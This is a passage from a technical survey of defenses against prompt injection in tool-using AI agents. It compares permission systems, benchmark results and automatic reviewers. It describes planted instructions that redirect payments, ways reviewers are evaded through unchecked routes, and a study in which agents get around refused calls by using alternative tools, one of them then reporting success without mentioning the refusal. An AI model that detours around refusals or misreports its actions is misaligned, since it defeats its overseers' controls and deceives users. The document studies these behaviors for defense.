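2. If so, a language model reads the result and rewrites the rule for the task. Rules that a person wrote for all tasks stay the same.

An update can narrow the rule, for example by limiting payments to the right account once the agent has found it. An update can also widen the rule. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack finds a link to an employee's blog and needs permission to open it.

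The first step keeps planted text from influencing whether an update happens, but in the second step the model reads that text while deciding what to permit. Shi and colleagues used AgentDojo to test attacks aimed at the updates, and the success rate rose only from 2.2 to 4.0 percent. But few AgentDojo tasks require the agent to change its plan because of what it reads. In *Trident*'s tests, where nearly all tasks did, 7.0 to 41.8 percent of attacks on Progent succeeded when the user approved every update.

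Developers can also write the updates themselves. For example, if the tool `get_recipient` returns only trusted accounts, a fixed instruction can add each one to the list of permitted recipients, so no language model has to read the result to change the rule.

Sapien restricts where the data can affect the rule. Suppose a user asks the agent to do the tasks on a to-do list at a certain web address. The rule at first looks like this:

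```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

At first, the agent can only open this page. It then has Sapien fill the gap, `defer(gen_todo)`. `gen_todo` turns the page's contents into a new request, and the rule writer produces a rule for it. If the page lists two tasks, forwarding an invoice to accounting and emailing Alice a summary of a file, the agent can then send only those two emails, to fixed recipients.

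Tiffany and colleagues argue that this still follows the user's wishes, because a user who delegates tasks to a page has in effect made the page part of the request. In a similar AgentDojo task, an allowlist written at the start left out `send_email` as too risky, so the task failed when the to-do list asked for a reply. Sapien allowed the reply, but only to the sender of the list.

Unlike Progent, Sapien lets untrusted text influence the rule only at a point that the rule writer chose before reading any data. But this is little help if the attacker can edit the page, since the attacker can add a task to the list. Tiffany and colleagues account for this in their security tests by assuming that a gap allows every call if an attacker could have influenced the text that fills it. For the caterer's email, Sapien would probably leave such a gap, and the attacker's two lines would be part of the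 text that fills it.

### Separating the cause of a call from its authorization

SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), lets the agent read everything. Untrusted text may prompt the agent to propose a call, but permission for that call must come from another source.

At the start of a task, SARA uses the user's request to list the permitted effects and their limits. Whenever a tool returns text, a language model checks whether the text by itself proposes an action that one of the tools could carry out. The model does not judge whether the proposal is malicious. If a payment reference contains an instruction to send 1,000 euros to a certain account, SARA records the tool, the amount and the account. SARA makes no such record for an account number that appears only as contact information.

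After the first proposal, SARA reviews every call that has an effect on the outside world, for the rest of the task. Such a call has to pass three tests:

- Its effect is within the limits of the user's request.
- The information it relies on comes from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
- Each argument comes from the request or an earlier result, or is a harmless default.

This lets the agent use an account number it found in the transaction list, even though the user never mentioned it. But an attacker could try to exploit the third test. If the agent looks up the account from the planted instruction, the number also appears in a legitimate result. SARA therefore doesn't accept a later result as support for a value if the value first appeared in such a proposal.

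Taken literally, this could also block correct payments. If the caterer's honest invoice lists an account for payment and the company's records contain the same account, SARA would not accept the records as support.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini, SARA reduced the attack success rate from 15.8 to 0.06 percent on AgentDojo and from 16.1 to 0.17 percent on AgentDyn. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it reduced the rates from over 30 to about 0.6 percent. When there were no attacks, agents using SARA had a task completion rate 6 to 12 percentage points lower than unprotected agents. With CaMeL, the completion rate was 16 to 40 points lower, although attacks succeeded at most 0.28 percent of the time.

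The researchers also switched off parts of SARA. When it no longer kept track of proposed actions, the attack success rate rose to 3.4 percent on AgentDojo and 3.0 percent on AgentDyn. When it could not use earlier results as support, almost no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63 to 53 percent on AgentDojo and from 55 to 42 percent on AgentDyn.

SARA relies on language models to recognize proposals and to judge whether a call has enough support, and both judgments can be wrong. Recognizing the first proposal is especially important because SARA does not fully review any call until it has done so. The tests exclude tasks where the user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions it finds.

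### Trident's layers and templates

Trident divides the work among three language models. The planner chooses the tool calls without reading any untrusted text. The data model reads that text but has no tools. The rule writer receives only the user's request, the administrator's rule and the tools' documentation. The monitor checks everything these models produce.

There are three layers of rules. For the caterer example, they look like this:

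| Layer | Who writes it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Root rule | administrator | emails to colleagues and known vendors, payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file, and other office tasks |
| Task ceiling | rule writer | one such payment, and emails to Jane and one vendor contact |
| Task rule at the start | rule writer | reading Jane's email and replying to her |

The task rule doesn't permit a payment at first, because nobody has identified the vendor yet. For such cases, the administrator has written templates, which are rules with a blank. One template permits a single payment of at most $5,000 to an account θ, provided that θ comes from the company's own vendor records. The rule writer can select this template for the task and make it stricter, for example by lowering the maximum to $2,500 if the user has set that limit. It can't write a new template or loosen an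 existing one.

Before the agent reads anything, the monitor checks that each layer fits inside the one above it. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a rule P allows at any point, and L(P) the set of sequences of calls that it allows. The conditions are

A(task rule) ⊆ A(ceiling) ⊆ A(root rule)

L(task rule) ⊆ L(ceiling) ⊆ L(root rule)

A(template with θ) ⊆ A(ceiling), for every permitted θ

The condition on sequences is needed because two rules can allow the same calls but in different orders. A task rule that let the agent reply to Jane before reading her email could pass the first check and fail the second. If a check fails, the monitor gives the rule writer a counterexample and lets it try again, up to a fixed number of times.

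The agent then carries out the task as follows:

1. The planner opens Jane's email. The monitor stores the text and gives the planner only a reference to it, called a handle.
2. The planner sends the data model a form with questions about the email. It learns that the email contains an invoice and that the vendor is Panera. The amount and a draft reply remain hidden behind handles.
3. The planner looks up Panera in the vendor records. The monitor enters Panera's account in the template, which adds one payment to the task rule.
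4. The planner proposes to pay the hidden amount to this account. The monitor checks that it is at most $5,000, and the host makes the payment.
5. The planner sends the draft reply to the caterer and tells Jane that everything is done.

The attacker's bank account comes from the email, not the vendor records, so the root rule forbids paying it. The rule also forbids sending the attendee list to the attacker's address. The monitor refuses both calls without asking the user.

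The amount is less protected because no trusted record contains it. An attacker who can edit the invoice could make the agent overpay Panera, up to the $5,000 limit.

If the root rule allows a call but the task's own rules don't, Trident asks the user. For example, the caterer might request a second payment, a small fee for damage. The user can approve this one call, and the agent would need approval again to repeat it. The user can also ask for an amendment, such as permission for further payments to Panera during this task. The rule writer then drafts the amendment from the user's words, the monitor checks it against the root rule, and the user confirms the final version. An amendment can exceed the task ceiling, but it expires when the task ends.

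As an exception, the monitor approves a call without showing it to the user if all of the call's arguments are trusted. Arguments that the planner writes itself generally count as trusted. If the planner mistakenly paid a known vendor twice and wrote the second amount itself, the ceiling might therefore not stop the payment, and the user would not see a request to approve it.

### Counting what an attacker can influence

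The planner's choices still depend on the caterer's email, but only through the answers the planner receives. Trident limits these answers instead of marking every later step as untrusted. Each visible answer comes from a fixed set of possibilities, and the monitor counts it as log₂ of the number of possibilities, in bits. A yes-or-no answer counts as 1 bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Hidden values count as zero bits because the planner doesn't see them.

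The administrator sets a budget β for these answers. A second budget, σ, covers replies that tell the planner only whether a call or a question succeeded. An attacker could use these replies too, for example by causing a failure that leads the planner to try something else.

Suppose the planner receives k replies that untrusted data can influence, with d₁, d₂, …, dₖ possible values. The number of different sequences of replies is then at most

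d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ = 2^(log₂ d₁ + log₂ d₂ + … + log₂ dₖ) ≤ 2^(β+σ)

The last step holds because the monitor stops giving such replies when the budget runs out. The planner's other information is trusted, so the same replies always lead to the same calls if the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay the same. An attacker can therefore make the task unfold in at most 2^(β+σ) different ways. The proof also covers cases where later questions depend on earlier answers. The researchers checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

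With β = 3 and σ = 2, the limit is 2⁵ = 32. In the caterer example, with one form and one proposed payment, only 10 courses are possible. If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the course.

The bound is much less restrictive for realistic tasks. In tests without a limit, the median task used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 bits for success or failure, depending on the model. Even a total of 24 bits allows about 17 million courses of action. The bound also doesn't cover the contents of hidden values, such as the amount on the invoice. It doesn't measure harm either, since a single bit is enough to cause harm if the rule permits a harmful choice. The rules and the user's approvals therefore matter more for security than the number of bits.

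### Results on ReplanInject

Trident's developers created ReplanInject, a benchmark that tests these systems on data-dependent tasks. Of its 45 tasks, 43 are data-dependent, compared with 20 of AgentDojo's 97. Each task has two possible goals for the attacker and four ways of wording the planted text, which gives 360 attacked runs. The researchers repeated all runs three times. The planted text is always inside content that the agent has to read, so a system can't do well by ignoring that content.

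In one task, which resembles the refund, the user asks the agent to compare two offers and pay the cheapest supplier that can deliver on time, using the account from earlier payments. A planted note in one offer gives a different account. Trident's planner received no information about the offers except whether each met the deadline, and it then took the account from the transaction history. It paid the right supplier in all three runs. An unprotected agent paid the attacker every time, and Progent's agent did so twice, after an update to its rule.

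The researchers calculated the attack success rate under two assumptions about the user. A permissive user approves every request. A careful user rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, so an attack succeeds only if it can proceed without such a request. Real users probably fall somewhere in between, depending on how closely they read the requests.

The table shows the results for attacked runs. In each cell, the first figure is for GPT-4.1 and the second is for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

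| System | Tasks completed (%) | Attack success, permissive user (%) | Attack success, careful user (%) | Approval requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.2 / 58.9 | 68.1 / 12.9 | same | none |
| CaMeL | 9.8 / 8.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | same | none |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1 / 3.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 | same | none |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6 / 75.2 | 6.5 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.19 / 1.46 |
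| Progent | 35.4 / 55.7 | 33.1 / 7.0 | 11.9 / 5.8 | 2.09 / 1.17 |
| Trident | 54.2 / 64.4 | 4.1 / 3.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.91 / 1.18 |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped nearly all attacks but completed few tasks. In almost half of its runs, with and without attacks, CaMeL refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. Progent was less secure even with a careful user, probably because some updates widened the rule without mentioning the attacker's target.

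The researchers also tested Trident and Progent with two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. With gpt-oss-120b, Trident completed 55.2 percent of the attacked tasks and Progent completed 33.9 percent. With Gemma 4 31B, Trident completed 74.2 percent and Progent completed 68.7 percent. When the user was permissive, attacks on Trident succeeded less than 5 percent of the time with both models.

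With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident. Its advantage came from the 18 tasks where the content determines which actions to take, and on these it asked the user about twice per run. On the other 27 tasks, the two systems were almost equal, at 88.6 percent for FIDES and 89.5 percent for Trident. On AgentDojo with the same model, FIDES with approvals completed 83.9 percent of attacked tasks, slightly more than Trident's 82.4 percent.

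A user's approval has different effects in FIDES and Trident. FIDES's planner read text derived from untrusted data in 73 percent of its runs with GPT-4.1 and 90 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After that, the user's review was the only protection. In Trident, even an approved call has to satisfy the root rule. Trident also relied less on the user. When the user could approve at most one call per run, Trident completed 48.1 percent of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 57.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 31.1 and 54.7 percent for FIDES.

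Trident did worst when the user relied most on the data to determine the agent's actions. On the 18 tasks where the content determined the actions, it completed the task in only 22 to 41 percent of attacked runs. On the three tasks where the user told the agent to do what an email said, 14 to 28 percent of attacks succeeded with a permissive user.

Trident also completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent when there is no attack. With GPT-4.1, it completed 60.7 percent, compared with about 86 percent. The researchers examined 48 failed runs. In 27, the planner had chosen the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the data model had answered incorrectly or the planner had stopped too early. Only one failed because the planner needed to read hidden text. Better models might therefore complete many more tasks with the same restrictions, although the researchers did not test this.

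The researchers used newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, to help with the proofs, but deliberately chose older ones as agents because developers have trained newer models to resist this kind of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already resisted every AgentDojo attack without any protection. The results therefore show how well each system protects an agent that often falls for planted text, but they provide little evidence of how often the newest agents do.

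The comparison may also favor Trident because its developers designed the benchmark. They ran CaMeL and Progent with rules written for AgentDojo, which has the same tools but different tasks.

To test whether handwriting Trident's root rules was worthwhile, the researchers replaced them with generic ones that let the agent read anything but required the task rule or the user to permit every change. With GPT-4.1, Trident then completed 52.5 percent of attacked tasks instead of 54.2 percent, and approval requests rose from 0.91 to 1.07 per run. The attack success rate rose from 4.1 to 5.8 percent with a permissive user and remained zero with a careful one. On this benchmark, Trident's results depended mostly on the rules that the models wrote for each task. The administrator's root rules helped mainly by refusing some harmful calls before a user could approve them by mistake.

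## Hiding a tool, refusing a call or asking a person

A permission rule has an effect only if the host enforces it. During an inbox summary, for example, the host can prevent a payment before the model chooses a call, when the model proposes one, or when the request reaches the bank. The table shows the options and what happens if planted text has hijacked the agent.

| What the host does | What it can restrict | What happens if the agent is hijacked |
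|---|---|---|
| Leaves `send_money` out of the tool list | whole tools | The agent can't call it, but another tool may have the same effect |
| Lists the tool but blocks its selection | whole tools | The same |
| States the limits in the prompt | anything one can put into words | The agent can ignore the limits |
| Checks each call in the monitor | tools, arguments, order and totals | The monitor refuses every call that the rule forbids |
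| Withholds the credential for payments | whatever the bank's access rights distinguish | The bank rejects the payment |
| Asks a person | any single call | The payment goes through unless the person notices the problem |

A model can still try to call a hidden tool, for example if it used that tool earlier in the conversation, so the host has to refuse calls to tools that are not on the current list. Hiding tools is also useful when there is no attacker. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn because this makes the model's choices more accurate.

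Some providers let the host keep the full list of tools and restrict which ones the model can choose in each request. OpenAI calls this setting `allowed_tools`, and Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* documents a similar one, `allowed_function_names`. The effect is similar to masking the tools' names in the softmax. For the refund, the host could allow only `list_transactions` in the first request and both tools in the second. But neither setting restricts arguments, so the monitor still has to check the recipient and the amount.

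Limits in the prompt only inform the model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the host adds a message at the start about which folders the agent can write to, whether it has network access and when it should ask the user (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). An agent that follows the message wastes fewer steps on calls that the host would refuse.

Withholding a credential works even if a call bypasses the monitor. If the host has only read access to the bank account, the bank rejects any payment. However, access rights are usually coarse. A bank might distinguish reading from paying, but it is unlikely to offer a right to pay Maria 50 euros once. Withholding a credential also works only if the agent can't get one another way, such as by reading a file.

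### The cost of changing the tool list

To avoid processing the whole conversation again at each step of a task, providers store the results of earlier processing and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the tool definitions come first, then the system instructions, then the messages. If the host changes a tool definition, the provider has to process everything again.

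With Claude Opus 5.5, reusing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) costs $0.20, and processing and storing them again costs $5. If the banking assistant's conversation contains 100,000 tokens, including that text in the next request costs 2 cents when the tool list is unchanged and 50 cents when the host has just added `send_money`.

Editing the tool list can also make the agent lose its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that newer Claude models tie each stored piece of reasoning to everything before it, including the tool definitions. If the definitions have changed, the provider either rejects the request or drops the reasoning.

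Hosts can avoid both problems by leaving the original tool list unchanged. OpenAI offers `allowed_tools` partly for this reason. Anthropic's setting for tool selection, `tool_choice`, is less useful because changing it still invalidates the stored messages, which make up most of a long conversation. On newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1, its only options are to let the model choose or to turn all tools off. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe another method, in beta since July 2026, in which the host adds or removes a tool with a new message at the end of the conversation, so the earlier text stays the same. Codex similarly appends a message when its permissions change.

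A monitor avoids these problems too, since a refusal is another result at the end of the conversation. But the agent wastes a step on each refused call. A host could therefore start by hiding the tools that the task clearly doesn't need, and let the monitor make the decisions that depend on later results.

### Verbalized action masking

A model can learn during training to choose from a list in its prompt. *VAM* (verbalized action masking) tests this in chess. The prompt contains the position, all legal moves and a list of the moves currently allowed. The model answers with one move, and a program checks whether it is on the list. If not, the model receives a penalty and the attempt ends. The list is only text, so the model can still write a move that isn't on it, which a softmax mask would prevent.

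The purpose is to make the model try different moves. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers earn rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. The last answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so training makes the last answer more likely. If the model makes the same move in all four answers, the rewards are equal and it learns nothing from comparing them.

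VAM therefore shortens the list of allowed moves. The chess engine Stockfish rates every move in advance. If the best move is not among the model's answers, the program removes the moves the model has already tried from the list and prompts the model again. This repeats until the model finds the best move or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 100,000 positions and tested them on 10,000 puzzles. Both solved more puzzles with VAM than with ordinary GRPO, with the same number of sampled answers. The smaller model with VAM did better than the larger one without it. In full games against Stockfish at its lowest skill level, models trained with VAM also made better moves on average. The models for these games were trained on positions from play against an engine, which improved full games but worked less well for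 puzzles than the fixed set of positions.

The comparison models had the same kind of prompt and the same checker, but their lists did not shrink. The experiment therefore shows that changing the list helps a model explore, but it doesn't test whether a model still follows the list when it reads planted instructions to do something else. The method also requires a finite list of actions, which tool calls with free-form arguments don't have.

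### Closing other routes

A monitor protects the bank account only if every route to it passes through the monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle complete mediation, and it is easy to violate when an agent has many tools. Codex, for example, runs its shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. Bolin notes that the sandbox doesn't cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

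Anthropic closed a similar gap in its hosted agents in October 2026. Developers could already limit which internet hosts an agent's sandbox could contact, and that limit now also covers the agent's tools for searching the web and fetching pages.

The same update added a stateful rule for fetching pages. An agent can open an address only if that address has already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message, a search result or a page the agent fetched earlier. An address that appears only in the model's own output doesn't count. Without this rule, a hijacked agent could leak a secret by putting it in an address on the attacker's website and opening that address. Even with the rule, an attacker could put several links on a page and learn a little from which one the agent opens.

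A reviewer can look much more effective than it is if the agent can act in ways the reviewer doesn't check. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of the automatic reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about managing software systems, the reviewer missed 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked. In many cases, the agent made the risky change through a file edit that the reviewer did not check. The test may have used an earlier version, since Anthropic now describes the reviewer as covering every tool call. We also can't infer much about ordinary use from the error rate, because fewer requests are ambiguous there.

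### Narrow tools and sandboxes

The monitor also has to determine what a call will do. The call `send_money("Maria", 50)` specifies the recipient and the amount. But if the agent can run shell commands, it might propose `python refund.py`, whose effect depends on the contents of that file. The monitor can't check a condition on the recipient because this call has no recipient argument. Even if the monitor reads the file, it may not be able to determine what the script will do, because no program can do this for every program.

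Users often remove the remaining protection themselves. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python". OpenAI's documentation for Codex's automatic reviewer, *Auto-review*, recommends more specific rules, such as allowing `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. Even this rule allows more than it appears to, because the agent may be able to edit the tests before running them.

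Replacing a general tool with a narrower one makes the rule simpler. OpenAI advises developers not to let the model fill in arguments that the program already has. For the refund, the developer could replace `send_money(recipient, amount)` with `refund(transaction)`, and the host would look up the sender and the amount. A hijacked agent could still refund the wrong payment, but it couldn't choose a new account or a larger sum.

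When an agent needs a general tool, a sandbox can restrict the tool's effects without interpreting the command. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit files in certain folders and run local commands, but it can't access the network. These limits apply to `python refund.py` whatever the file contains, so the program can't contact the bank.

However, a sandbox doesn't check whether an action is what the user wants. A hijacked agent could still delete all the files it is allowed to edit. If the developer opened the network to the bank's address and left the credential in the sandbox, the agent could make any payment. It would be safer to keep the credential outside the sandbox and let the agent pay only through the narrow refund tool.

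### Deployed systems in late 2026

Codex has three main modes. In the default mode, the user has to approve actions that go beyond the sandbox. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to approve them. Full Access mode has no sandbox.

Claude Code also lets users approve actions themselves, use an automatic reviewer or skip the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the reviewer as a classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The reviewer became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026.

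Claude Code applies fixed rules first, so an action that the user or administrator has ruled out never reaches the classifier. The classifier then checks the action against the user's request and the current situation, such as whether code is going to a public or private repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked this because the role didn't match the request.

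Codex and Claude Code both limit how long an agent can continue after refusals. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

Microsoft is developing controls that change an agent's access to company systems during a task. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes three parts:

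- Dynamic Permissions ties the agent's access to its task and to the time the task takes. The agent can never have more rights than the employee responsible for it.
- Dynamic Agent Risk continually estimates how risky the agent's behavior is, based on signals from its activity, data, devices and networks.
- Dynamic Conditional Access uses this estimate to reduce the agent's access or require a person's approval.

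For example, if an agent reads a suspicious document, the company could let it keep reading data but block it from changing anything. At the highest risk levels, the company could isolate or stop the agent. The risk estimate works somewhat like the score in Omnigent, but it can also use information from outside the session.

Dynamic Permissions is part of Entra, Microsoft's system for managing identities and access. *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026) describes a preview version from November. Dynamic Permissions also helps administrators find agents that have more access than they need. Because Entra controls access to a company's applications, it can restrict an agent even if the agent's own host has no monitor. Neither account includes measurements of how well these controls recognize risky behavior or how often they interrupt legitimate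 work.

### How carefully people review requests

Asking a person is useful only if that person considers the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but that may be because they prefer a different approach, not because the plans are dangerous.

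In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them that it was about permissions. During each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent) and missed six that a tester had refused.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and their refusal rates may be too low. Still, the decline suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive. Systems such as Trident, which asked about once per run, give people more time to consider each request.

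Frequent permission requests also lead users to turn them off. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks, and that 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command.

### Automatic reviewers and their errors

An automatic reviewer can handle many more requests than a person. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so it had to stop and ask the user only three times instead of 720.

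The table shows how often the reviewers missed actions they should have blocked. The March figures for Claude Code are Anthropic's, as reported by the blog gu-log (2026).

| Reviewer | Test | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17 |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7 |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | the dangerous commands from the study with testers | 11 |
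| Claude Code, August 2026 | synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization | 7 |
| Codex, April 2026 | synthetic actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 9.7 |
| Codex, April 2026 | synthetic prompt injections | 0.7 |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't show which reviewer is better. The 17 percent is also uncertain because it represents only nine of 52 actions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. The lowest rate, 0.7 percent, covers only injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included deletions and tampering with data, the reviewer missed 9.8 percent. They considered many of these cases too minor to block.

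Apollo Research's attacks also show that a reviewer can improve. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first. Anthropic then gave it more information about the user's environment, which helped it catch about half of the attacks it had missed in a set that the company had never seen. However, the classifier also began to miss about 2 percent of the attacks it had caught before.

False alarms are rare but add up over a long task. In March, Claude Code's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real calls. A faster first stage had flagged 8.5 percent, and a second stage cleared most of them. But it also cleared some dangerous calls. The first stage alone missed 1.8 percent of synthetic attempts to leak data, while the two stages together missed 5.7 percent.

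Much of the protection against prompt injection now comes from the models themselves. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models with the classifier, but only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded without it, so the test shows little about how much the classifier adds. OpenAI's reviewer made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, lowering the attack success rate from 19.0 to 5.8 percent. The comparison between the companies is less reliable, because the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

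Automatic reviewers can't replace fixed limits, because planted text that misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too. Trębacz and colleagues report that in their own tests they found ways to make Codex's reviewer approve commands it should have refused. They also warn that the reviewer never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox, and that an agent with hidden aims could make a harmful request look harmless. Fixed rules don't depend on the reviewer's judgment. Anthropic's auto mode still applies them, so its classifier can't approve a payment through a tool that a rule forbids.

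## Making a refusal hold when another route exists

A rule that forbids one tool may leave the agent other tools that do the same thing. Suppose the bank offers both `send_money` and `schedule_payment`, and the monitor refuses a `send_money` call that would pay a stranger. If no rule covers `schedule_payment`, the agent can still make the payment. Developers often write rules tool by tool, and models have learned to look for another way when a step fails. Reinforcement learners may learn to avoid a supervisor over many episodes, but a language-model agent can get around a refusal within a single task, without an attacker and without breaking any rule the monitor checks.

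The same persistence is useful when a tool is broken. If `send_money` fails because a server is down, scheduling Maria's refund is sensible. The host therefore has to stop the agent from trying other routes after a refusal but let it try them after a fault.

### Refusals that look like faults

When the monitor refuses a call, the host returns a short text to the model instead of the tool's result. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of three hosts: OpenAI's Agents SDK, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three deliver a refusal in the same form as a tool error, so the model can tell them apart only by the wording.

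Tool developers often add recovery hints to error messages, such as "If `send_money` is unavailable, `schedule_payment` can make the payment instead," because agents recover from faults more often when the message names another tool. Such a hint is useful after a fault, but after a refusal it shows the agent a way around the rule. A refusal can include a hint if the tool checks permissions itself and adds its usual hint, or if the author of the rule writes a suggestion into the refusal. The hint can also arrive later, in the result of another tool.

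Lian and colleagues found such hints in public software. In settings files for Gemini CLI, at least 62 of 403 different refusal messages included another way to continue. Most of this advice was harmless, but some accompanied security rules. They also examined the 99 most downloaded servers on the software registry npm that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. At least 26 returned failure messages with recovery hints, and three of those included another route in a refusal or access error. Most Gemini CLI rules against shell commands were narrow, with 437 of 468 matching only a particular command prefix or pattern.

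### The same failure as a refusal and as a fault

To measure the effect of a hint, Lian and colleagues wrote 43 scenarios about files, email, payments, cloud access, software and personal records. In each one, the agent's first call fails, and a second tool could bring about exactly the same effect. They varied two things:

- The message gives the reason for the failure as a refusal by the host's policy or as a technical fault, or gives no reason.
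- The second tool is missing, available without a hint, named in another tool's result, or named in the failure message itself.

This gives 12 combinations, each run five times per scenario on nine low-cost models. Some runs were missing for one model, which left 23,056 in total. The tools were simulated, and a script checked whether the agent called the second tool with arguments that would produce the effect. Such a call counts as a recovery after a fault, but after a refusal the agent should have stopped and told the user.

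The table shows how often agents used the second tool in the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests. The hint is in the failure message.

| Model | Refusal, no hint (%) | Refusal, hint (%) | Fault, no hint (%) | Fault, hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 100 | 38 | 99 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30 | 88 | 67 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22 | 86 | 50 | 99 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15 | 77 | 65 | 97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 75 | 53 | 94 |
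| GPT-5.4-nano | 3 | 72 | 17 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | 46 | 21 | 84 |
| Kimi K3 | 18 | 17 | 55 | 62 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6 | 3 | 27 | 43 |

Without a hint, every model used the second tool less often after a refusal than after a fault. When the message gave no reason, the models behaved much as they did after a fault. They seem to look for another route unless they read that someone has forbidden the action.

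With a hint, seven of the nine models reached the refused effect in 46 to 100 percent of runs, compared with 3 to 30 percent without one. This happened even though the refusal still stated that the host's policy had denied the call. GPT-4o-mini no longer treated refusals differently from faults. The hint didn't have to be persuasive. GPT-6 Luna reached the refused effect in 76 percent of runs when another tool's result merely listed the second tool as "related".

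Agents were no less likely to get around a refusal when the action was more serious. Across all nine models, agents given a hint achieved 62 percent of the refused effects that the researchers rated high-risk, such as turning off multi-factor authentication, compared with 60 percent of medium-risk effects and 48 percent of low-risk ones, though there were only three low-risk scenarios.

In these runs, the researchers had scripted the conversation up to the failure. The behavior doesn't depend on the script, because it also appeared when they let four of the models plan every call themselves. When the refusal included a hint, GPT-4o-mini reached the blocked effect in 91 percent of the runs where it was refused, GPT-6 Luna in 77 percent, GPT-5.4-nano in 55 percent and DeepSeek Flash in 13 percent.

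Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash were the only models whose behavior after a refusal barely changed with the hint, and DeepSeek Flash usually just answered the user. But with a hint, Kimi K3 recovered from only 62 percent of faults and DeepSeek Flash from only 43 percent, while the other models recovered from at least 84 percent. Their good behavior after refusals therefore comes partly from a general tendency not to try a second tool. Kimi K3 still had the largest gap of any model between faults and refusals with a hint, at 45 percentage points, so a model can follow a hint selectively. No model in the study tried a second tool rarely after refusals and often after faults.

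### Rules for tools and rules for effects

Lian and colleagues repeated the test with real software, using OpenAI's Agents SDK and a standard file server. The user asked the agent to put a file of invented customer data into a folder that an outside company collected every night, which the host's policy forbade. They compared two versions of the rule:

- The tool-scoped rule blocked only the tool for moving files into that folder.
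- The effect-scoped rule blocked every tool that could write to that folder.

Under the tool-scoped rule, GPT-4o-mini encountered the refusal in every run. Without a hint, it stopped in all ten runs. With a hint, it put the file in the folder in nine out of ten. In those nine runs it used a tool named in neither the rule nor the hint, so blocking the tool named in the hint would not have stopped it. It then reported success to the user without mentioning the refusal.

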